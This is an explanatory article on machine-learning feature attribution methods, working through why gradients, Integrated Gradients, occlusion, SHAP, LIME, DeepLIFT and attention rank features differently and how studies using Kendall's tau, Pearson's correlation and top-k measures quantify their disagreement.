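# Why explanation methods rank features differently, and whether an ideal explanation exists

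## How explanation methods rank features

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a score. Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, a sentence or one applicant's row in a bank's table. It returns a number, called the prediction, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. The parts of the input, such as pixels, words or columns, are its features. An explanation method takes the model and the input and returns an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Sorting the features by score gives a ranking. If a model chooses among several classes, f is the model's output for one class, and each class has its own attribution.

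Such rankings can reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier correctly labelled 94% of the posts held back from training. But the explanations gave high scores to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

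Scores can be negative. In another example from the same paper, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A ranking by signed score puts a feature with a negative score at the bottom, while a ranking by size alone may put it near the top. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that the better choice depends on the data. The sign is informative for handwritten digits that are always white. For ordinary photographs, they got clearer pictures from size alone, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign.

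A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global explanation covers how a model behaves across all its inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues warn against treating one as the other, since a feature that matters across the whole dataset may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. SAGE, a global method described in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), divides a model's overall predictive performance among the features, whereas a local method divides up one prediction. The methods below are all local.

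In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two separate ways a local explanation can be good. It is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. To show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, they invented a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because they trust the nicer-looking explanations, yet the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the convincing explanation beside it for the model's actual reasoning.

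They also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation approximates the model and so always loses some information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both the distinction and the idea of degrees.

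### The methods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) sorts most of the common methods into two groups. Gradient-based methods differentiate the model. Perturbation-based methods alter the input and record how the output changes, so they work on any model, including one whose internals are secret. DeepLIFT and attention weights, which also appear below, use other quantities from inside a neural network. In the formulas, xᵢ is the value of feature i, d is the number of features, and x′ is the baseline, a reference input such as a black image against which some methods measure contributions.

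The simplest method is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. In a linear model, they reasoned, the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of f:

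score(i) = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

The gradient is the rate at which the prediction moves when the feature changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues used only its size, and for a colour pixel they took the largest value among the three colour channels. Others keep the sign.

Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the value of the feature:

score(i) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model, where a feature with weight wᵢ contributes wᵢxᵢ to the total. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black pixels have the value 0, multiplying by the input always gives them a score of 0, so the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

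SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

score(i) = (1/n) · Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + ε), with a fresh ε from a normal distribution N(0, σ²) for each copy

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of an image. They had moved in a straight line between two images that no human could tell apart and found that the derivative for a single pixel swung sharply. They suspected that such swings cause much of the speckle in gradient maps, and that this speckle is of little use for understanding the model. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well on their images, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

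All three of these methods depend on derivatives at or near the input, and a derivative can vanish where a feature clearly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

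score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the prediction minus the baseline prediction. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline for images and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation.

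Occlusion removes a feature and records the drop in the prediction:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x with feature i masked)

Masking is the rule used to represent a feature's absence. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and watched how the classifier's output changed. When the square covered the dog's face in a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still in view.

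LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, masks many features at once. It first divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then creates thousands of variants with random pieces missing, obtains the model's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model g to the results. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

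Here z is a variant of the input, z′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which pieces z retains, and D is a distance used to make variants closer to the original count for more. The non-zero weights in g are the scores, and a cap on their number keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

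DeepLIFT works backwards through a neural network layer by layer. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compare the activation of every neuron on the input with its activation on a reference input, which is their word for a baseline. For a neuron that turns a single value x into y, the basic rule replaces the derivative with a ratio of differences,

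m = Δy/Δx

and these multipliers chain together from layer to layer as derivatives do. A feature's score is its total multiplier times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the scores satisfy completeness.

The DeepLIFT paper motivates its method with a small network whose output rises with i₁ + i₂ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. At i₁ = i₂ = 1, the gradient is zero for both inputs. Occlusion also gives zero for both, because removing either input leaves the sum at 1 and the output unchanged. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT attributes half of the output to each input.

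Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. Let v(S) be the prediction when only the features in the set S are present. Then

score(i) = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The formula looks forbidding, but it has a simple reading. Add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the prediction changes when feature i arrives, and average over all orders. The cost is the difficulty: d features have 2 to the power d subsets, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features.

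SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applies Shapley values to models by defining v(S) as the expected prediction given the values of the features in S. Because the exact calculation is so expensive, several approximations share the name:

- KernelSHAP is LIME's regression with different weights. A variant that retains k of d features gets the weight (d − 1)/(C(d, k) · k · (d − k)), where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every variant included, the regression returns the Shapley values exactly.
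- Deep-SHAP passes contributions back through a network as DeepLIFT does, with average values as the reference.
- Grad-SHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines taken at random from the data. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced the underlying formula as "expected gradients", which removes the need to settle on one baseline.

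The last candidate was not built as an explanation method. Many language models contain an attention mechanism, which combines the internal representations h₁, …, hₙ of the n words in a text into a weighted sum,

c = Σ αᵢhᵢ

Attention-based explanations take the weight αᵢ as the importance of word i. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) defines such an explanation as a vector of attention weights that one can treat as a ranking.

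They acknowledge a weakness in this reading, which is that the representation at position i may already contain information from other words by the time the model computes its attention weights. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer also has its own matrix of attention weights, A. Attention rollout combines these matrices by multiplying together (A + I)/2 from all layers, where I is the identity matrix. This assumes that information moves between words only according to the attention weights.

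### One prediction, five orders

A model with three features is enough to show what follows from all these definitions. Take

f = x₁ · x₂² + 2.5 · x₃

at the point (3, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero for every feature. The prediction is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, and the baseline prediction is 0.

The partial derivatives are x₂², 2x₁x₂ and 2.5, so the gradient scores are 1, 6 and 2.5. Multiplying them by the inputs 3, 1 and 1 gives 3, 6 and 2.5.

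Integrated Gradients averages the derivatives along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Points on this line have the form (3α, α, α), where the derivatives are α², 6α² and 2.5. Their averages as α runs from 0 to 1 are 1/3, 2 and 2.5. Multiplying these by the inputs 3, 1 and 1 gives 1, 2 and 2.5.

Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero. Removing either x₁ or x₂ eliminates the whole first term, which lowers the output by 3. Removing x₃ lowers it by 2.5.

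In the Shapley calculation, x₁ adds nothing if it comes before x₂ and adds 3 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of all orders, so x₁ gets a value of 1.5, and by the same argument so does x₂. The third feature always adds 2.5, so its value is 2.5.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 6 | 2.5 | x₂, x₃, x₁ |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | x₂, x₁, x₃ |
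| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | x₃, x₂, x₁ |
| Occlusion | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | x₁ and x₂ tied, then x₃ |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | x₃, then x₁ and x₂ tied |

Each method ranks the features in a different order. All the scores are positive, so ranking by absolute value would give the same orders. The feature x₃ ranks first under two methods and last under two others, although its score is always 2.5. The methods differ only in how they credit x₁ and x₂ for the term x₁ · x₂². Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both divide 3 between the two features, but in different proportions. Occlusion gives the full 3 to both x₁ and x₂, so its scores add up to 8.5, which is more than the prediction.

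KernelSHAP, run on every combination of features, reproduces the Shapley row. Grad-SHAP with zero as its only baseline reproduces the Integrated Gradients row, so two approximations of SHAP can disagree here. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT has a rule for products that gives each factor half the credit when the reference is zero. Its scores therefore depend on how the network computes the first term. They are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5 if the network multiplies x₁ by x₂², and 0.75, 2.25 and 2.5 if it multiplies x₁x₂ by x₂.

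The methods disagree even though the model is fully known, the arithmetic is exact, and each method correctly computes the quantity it defines. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement for the function min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3), where Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit and Shapley values split it equally. They wrote that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

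Real models have hundreds or thousands of features, and nobody can check their attributions by hand. Researchers have often judged a new explanation method by its rank correlation with established ones, which measures how similarly two methods order the features. Neely and colleagues objected that researchers who do this assume there is a single "ideal" ranking that every method should find. Their objection raises the questions of why methods that explain the same prediction order its features differently, and whether one of those orders could be the right one.

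## How agreement between two rankings is measured

Neely and colleagues measured the agreement of explanation methods with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares two rankings one pair of features at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same one of the two features higher, and discordant if they don't. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n features,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

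Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. A pair of tied features is neither concordant nor discordant, and a variant called tau-b adjusts the denominator to account for ties.

In the three-feature example, the gradient gives the order x₂, x₃, x₁ and gradient times input gives x₂, x₁, x₃. They agree on two of the three pairs and differ only on x₁ and x₃, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or +1/3. The gradient and Integrated Gradients differ only on x₂ and x₃, which also gives +1/3. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients agree only in ranking x₂ above x₁, so their tau is −1/3.

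Spearman's rank correlation uses the distance between a feature's positions in the two rankings. If dᵢ is that distance for feature i, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. For attributions a and b with averages ā and b̄,

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²)

Pearson's correlation between two sets of scores is 1 when one set is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks.

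| Pair of methods | Kendall | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | −0.33 | −0.50 | 0.06 |

The three statistics have different scales. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that Kendall's tau tends to be smaller than Spearman's correlation, as it is here. Pearson's correlation between the gradient and gradient times input is high, at 0.91, because both give x₂ by far the largest score.

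Measured agreement also depends on whether the scores keep their signs. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, show two attributions whose scores have the same sizes but not all the same signs. Spearman's correlation, computed on the sizes, is 1.00, while Pearson's correlation, computed on the signed scores, is −0.83.

### What data scientists count as disagreement

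Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies what counts as disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction. All but one thought that the scores of different methods were not directly comparable, since LIME returns the weights of a linear model while SHAP divides up the prediction. The data scientists instead compared the top features, typically the top 5 to 10. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these answers. The first four in the table use the k features with the largest scores, regardless of sign, and the last two use any set of features the user chooses.

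| Measure | What it computes | Complaint it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both methods select | The top features differ (21 of 25 people) |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k that both select and put in the same position | The order of the top features differs (18) |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top k that both select with the same sign | The direction of a contribution differs (19) |
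| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top k that both select with the same position and sign | All of the above |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over the chosen features | The relative order of particular features differs (16) |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features that both put in the same order | The relative order of particular features differs (16) |

One interviewee, for example, often checks whether salary matters more than credit score in loan approvals. A second interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards the denial of a loan in one explanation and against it in another.

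The same value means something different on each measure because random rankings score differently on each. On average, two random rankings of n features share k/n of their top k features, have 1/n of their top k in the same position, and put half of all pairs in the same order. Without ties, pairwise rank agreement equals (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 1/3 is equivalent to a pairwise agreement of about 0.67.

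For COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 5 of 7 features. Random rankings would have an average feature agreement of 5/7, about 0.71, and no two rankings could score below 0.6. Rank agreement is stricter because it counts a shared feature only if both methods put it in the same position. Suppose one method's top five are a, b, c, d, e and another's are z, a, b, c, d. Their feature agreement is 0.8, but their rank agreement is 0.

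### The effect of unimportant features

Most words in a text have little to do with the prediction, but Kendall's tau gives every pair of words the same weight. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) points out that swapping the top two features in a list lowers both Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation as much as swapping the bottom two.

Suppose that two methods put the same m features at the top, in the same order, and arrange the other n − m at random. Every pair that includes a top feature is concordant. The remaining pairs cancel out on average, so the expected value is

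E[τ] = 1 − (n − m)(n − m − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If two rankings agree perfectly on the top 3 of 20 words and order the rest at random, 54 of the 190 pairs include a top word, so the expected Kendall's tau is 54/190, or about 0.28. It is about 0.10 for the top 5 of 100 words and 0.05 for the top 5 of 200. Spearman's correlation is only slightly higher, at 0.39 for the 20 words and 0.14 for the 100. A user who reads only the top few words would see no disagreement in any of these cases.

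Neely and colleagues found a real example in a sentence from a film review. The methods' heatmaps look roughly alike, and almost all of them highlight the word "technically", yet the mean tau across methods is 0.01. In another of their examples, a pair of sentences from a test of logical inference, the methods highlight visibly different words, yet the mean tau is slightly higher, at 0.05. So we can't tell from a low tau alone whether two methods disagree about the words that matter.

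### Using Pearson's correlation instead

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that rank correlation is the wrong statistic for measuring agreement between explanation methods. Their example is the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method scores the first six words 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, and "great" 1.00. Another scores the first six in reverse, from 0.06 down to 0.01, and "great" 0.80. Both methods pick out "great" as the one word that matters, but Kendall's tau is −0.43 because it counts the reversed order of the other six. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores instead of the ranks, is 0.99.

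The example also shows that a single large score can determine Pearson's correlation. Without "great", the correlation of the other six words is exactly −1. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) shows that Pearson's correlation also becomes unstable when the scores barely vary.

Other measures that use the size of scores can miss changes at the top of a ranking. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran SHAP on the same model and inputs. Practically none of the ordinary distances between the runs' score vectors exceeded a baseline from randomly generated scores. But for one model trained on credit data, the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons between runs.

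Jukić and colleagues tested their proposal on four datasets: two of film reviews labelled positive or negative (SST-2 and IMDb), one of statements labelled subjective or objective (SUBJ), and one of questions about people or things (TREC). They used two models, a BiLSTM (an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions) and DistilBERT (a small transformer). They compared DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP, and left out LIME because it would have taken too long to run on every test example.

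They also tried to raise agreement by changing the models. They suspected that a network's internal representations of the words in a sentence become so similar that each one describes the whole sentence more than its own word. One remedy, called tying, penalizes the squared distance between each word's internal representation and its input representation during training. The table gives the average over all pairs of methods and five training runs.

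| Model and dataset | Kendall | Pearson | Kendall with tying | Pearson with tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, SUBJ | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| BiLSTM, TREC | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| DistilBERT, SUBJ | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, TREC | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
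| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The BiLSTM averages are inflated because DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of 1 on every dataset. Without that pair, the untied BiLSTM has a tau of 0.24 to 0.42 and a Pearson correlation of 0.43 to 0.67.

Jukić and colleagues took the higher Pearson values as a sign that tau had penalised trivial differences in score, but much of the increase could come from the change of scale. For two normally distributed variables, τ = (2/π) · arcsin(r), so a tau of 0.18 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.28 with no change in the underlying agreement. Attribution scores are not normally distributed, but by this rough conversion the change of scale accounts for more than half of the increase on DistilBERT. The Pearson values are still low, at only 0.20 to 0.27 for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues had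 also computed Pearson's and Spearman's correlations in their experiments and got results similar to those with tau.

Tying had a larger effect, and it lowered F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by at most three points. Another remedy, a penalty on conicity, pushes the words' representations away from their average. It worked less reliably. On TREC it raised the BiLSTM's tau from 0.37 to 0.77, but it made almost no difference to DistilBERT on SST-2 or TREC. Since tying raised both tau and Pearson's correlation, the low values for the original models must come partly from the models and not only from the statistic. But training with tying produces a different model, so agreement between explanations of that model doesn't show which explanation of the original was faithful.

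Agreement also depended on the example. It was lowest on examples that the model classified correctly throughout training (Pearson correlations of 0.24 to 0.34) and higher on examples where its predictions wavered (0.36 to 0.50). Jukić and colleagues suggest that easy examples contain so much evidence for the right answer that small changes hardly affect the prediction, which leaves the methods little to measure. They acknowledge that using agreement to evaluate methods assumes that most of them are close to the truth, which they could not verify.

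### Comparing only the top features

A more direct way to remove the influence of unimportant words is to compare only the k highest-ranked words. Jain and Wallace (2019) used Kendall's tau to compare attention weights with other explanations in *Attention is not Explanation*, and they already expected that restricting the comparison in this way would reduce the noise. However, the result depends on the choice of k. If k is too small, the comparison leaves out words that matter, and if it approaches the length of the sentence, any two methods will agree.

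Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, use the scores to set k separately for each sentence and method. Their procedure selects each word that scores higher than both its neighbours and the sentence average. They tested it with six methods on a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Integrated Gradients selected 7.3 words on average and a version of SHAP selected 4.5, while people asked to mark the important words chose about 4.

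Agreement is the share of methods that selected a word, averaged over all words that at least one method selected. For two methods, it ranges from 0.5, when they select no words in common, to 1, when their selections are identical. Compared with a fixed k of 4, the dynamic k raised agreement by only 0.02 for gradient times input and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients. It brought no improvement over a fixed k above 5.

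A follow-up paper, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), reports an average agreement of 0.61 between pairs of methods, which means that both methods selected only about a fifth of the words that at least one of them selected. Random selections of four words per sentence would give 0.54. Some of the disagreement arose because methods selected different words in the same phrase. The gradient selected the noun in nearly 2,000 two-word phrases such as "the ships", and in about half of these, gradient times input selected the article. When Kamp and colleagues counted whole phrases instead of words, agreement rose to 0.69, compared with 0.57 for random selections.

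The choice of threshold affected whether a method did better than chance. With the original threshold, Integrated Gradients had an agreement of 0.58 to 0.59 with the other methods and 0.60 with a random shuffle of its own scores. When Kamp and colleagues raised the threshold to the average of the positive scores alone, every method beat its shuffled version.

Top-k measures therefore don't remove the disagreement. Neely and colleagues replied to the suggestion by citing Krishna and colleagues, who had found widespread disagreement with such measures on tables, text and images. Part of that evidence is weaker than it seems. Krishna and colleagues report that, on news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which they describe as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. But this measure counts a word that moves by one place as a disagreement,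 and chance would give only about 0.02. Kamp and colleagues provide better evidence because their measure ignores order and they include a random baseline.

The longer the text, the more a low tau can reflect noise among unimportant words rather than disagreement about the important ones. If two methods agree perfectly on the top five words of a 200-word review and order the rest at random, tau averages about 0.05. In a 20-word sentence, agreement on the top word alone would give an average of 0.10. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT averaged only 0.05 for DistilBERT on the single sentences of SST-2, so noise among unimportant words is an unlikely explanation. On the same dataset, they averaged 0.87 for the BiLSTM. Tau can make a moderate disagreement look almost total, but this can't account for such a large gap between the two models.

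## How weakly the methods agree in experiments

Researchers began to judge explanation methods by their correlation with one another during a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace noted that papers on language models often presented attention weights as the reason for a prediction, though apparently no one had tested this. They proposed that if the weights explain a prediction faithfully, the weights should correlate with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Testing for correlation became a common way to grade new methods, and Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) called this practice "agreement as evaluation" in *Order in the Court*.

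### The dispute about attention

Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTMs with one attention layer to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital records, to answer questions about a text, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each test input, they computed Kendall's tau between the attention weights and each of two other word rankings. One came from leave-one-out, which is occlusion with one word deleted at a time, and the other from the size of each word's gradient, with the attention weights held fixed.

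The average tau between attention and the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. The gradient and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace used this gap to answer the objection that noise from unimportant words lowers tau, since that noise should also have lowered the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out.

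A simpler model, in which each word's internal representation hᵢ depended on that word alone, gave much higher values. Attention and the gradient then had an average tau of 0.48 to 0.84. Some of this increase follows from the arithmetic. With the attention weights fixed, and θ standing for the weights of the output layer, the gradient for word i is proportional to

Σⱼ αⱼ · (θ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

In a BiLSTM, every hⱼ can depend on word i, so the gradient combines attention weights from the whole text. In the simpler model, only the term with j = i remains, so αᵢ is a factor of the gradient. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that attention explains the simpler model well.

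For the second test, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights. In one negative film review, the model's attention focused on the word "waste". Moving it to "was" left the output at 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied mainly to this second test. They argued that a trained network computes its attention weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights from outside, separately for each input, so no actual model had produced the alternative explanations. They added that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding an alternative doesn't make the original false.

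Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to match the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. These models were just as accurate, although their weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the original ones, they used each set in a simple model that processes each word separately. On the IMDb film reviews, this model had an F1 of 0.86 with equal weights for all words, 0.91 with the original attention weights, and 0.70 with the alternative ones. So the original weights contained information about which words matter, even though other weights could also produce the predictions.

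Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing, but another of their results may help explain the low correlations. When they fixed all attention weights at the same value, F1 on 20 Newsgroups, a dataset of posts about hockey and baseball, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations between attention and the gradient on the same dataset, 0.08 and 0.13. If a model hardly needs its attention weights, there is little reason to expect them to match other measures of importance. But this can't be the whole explanation, because equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on hospital records of possible diabetes patients, and the correlations there were still only 0.38 and 0.47.

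Jain and Wallace had cautioned that gradients and leave-one-out were not ground truth either, but later researchers cited higher correlation with such methods as evidence that they had made attention more faithful. Bastings and Filippova, in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), asked why anyone would use attention as an explanation when methods designed for that purpose exist. Switching to those methods makes sense only if they are more dependable. Neely and colleagues tested whether they agree with one another.

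### Five datasets and two architectures

Neely and colleagues compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP and attention, and extended the analysis a year later in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. Two of their five datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, contain film reviews. The other three contain pairs of texts, labelled by whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and SNLI) or whether two Quora questions are duplicates. For each dataset, they trained a BiLSTM and a DistilBERT three times with different random seeds, and explained 500 test predictions from each trained model. For attention, they used raw attention weights for the BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT.

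The five methods other than attention had a mean tau of 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. These means leave out the two pairs of close relatives, Grad-SHAP with Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP with DeepLIFT. Averaging the published values by dataset gives:

| Dataset | Input | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | One sentence | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| IMDb | One review | 0.66 | 0.11 |
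| MNLI | Two sentences | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| SNLI | Two sentences | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Quora | Two questions | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Averaging over the datasets for particular pairs of methods gives:

| Pair | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Grad-SHAP | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP | 0.47 | 0.09 |
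| LIME, Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| LIME, DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Attention, each of the other five | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The fall from 0.87 to 0.05 for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on SST-2 is the largest for any pair. The DistilBERT values average 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Two random orderings of a 20-word sentence, about the usual length in SST-2, would give an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.16. For most sentences, then, the two methods' rankings are about as similar as two random orderings.

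Agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP averages 0.28 over both models, although both methods approximate SHAP. Lundberg and Lee derived Deep-SHAP by assuming that the features are independent and the network is linear, and the documentation of Captum, the library Neely and colleagues used, gives similar conditions for Grad-SHAP. If these conditions held, both methods would return the SHAP values and therefore agree. But the words of a sentence depend on one another, and neither network is linear. Neely and colleagues concluded that users can't treat the two methods as interchangeable, but said this didn't make either one wrong.

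Jain and Wallace objected to attention because it agreed poorly with methods that agreed well with each other. These results undermine that objection. For DistilBERT, attention agrees with the other methods slightly better (0.17) than they agree with each other (0.11), so if low agreement counted against attention, it would count at least as much against LIME or DeepLIFT. For the BiLSTM, attention does agree less than the others do, but equal attention weights changed that model's accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset.

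### Whether DeepLIFT suits transformers

DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP appear in most of these comparisons, so a poor fit between their rules and the transformer architecture could exaggerate the difference between the two models. DeepLIFT's basic rule applies to a neuron that turns one value into another, but a transformer also contains other kinds of operations. An attention layer multiplies attention weights by word representations, and both depend on the input. Layer normalisation divides each value by a measure of how much the values in the layer vary.

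Earlier work had already encountered this problem. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019), which applied DeepLIFT to the transformer BERT, describes the method as generally defined only for feed-forward networks and had to rewrite the backward calculation. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) analysed gradient times input and found that attention and layer normalisation both break conservation, the requirement that the scores' total stay the same from layer to layer. To fix this, it treats the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants during the explanation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) likewise modifies the products, normalisation and activation functions, but leaves the linear layers unchanged.

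The choice of rule can change the ranking considerably. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) tested layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through a network much as DeepLIFT does, on two small attention networks that compute exactly the same function but multiply their matrices in a different order. A version of the method designed for transformers gave the two networks attributions that correlated at only 0.79. Another version bypasses the softmax, the step that turns raw attention scores into weights. In ordinary transformers, it agreed substantially better with leave-one-out.

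Captum's documentation also lists three restrictions: Captum implements only one of DeepLIFT's two main rules, supports a limited number of activation functions, and can't reach the components inside the ready-made LSTMs of PyTorch, the framework it runs on. The last restriction applies to BiLSTMs, so the calculation may have been incomplete for both architectures.

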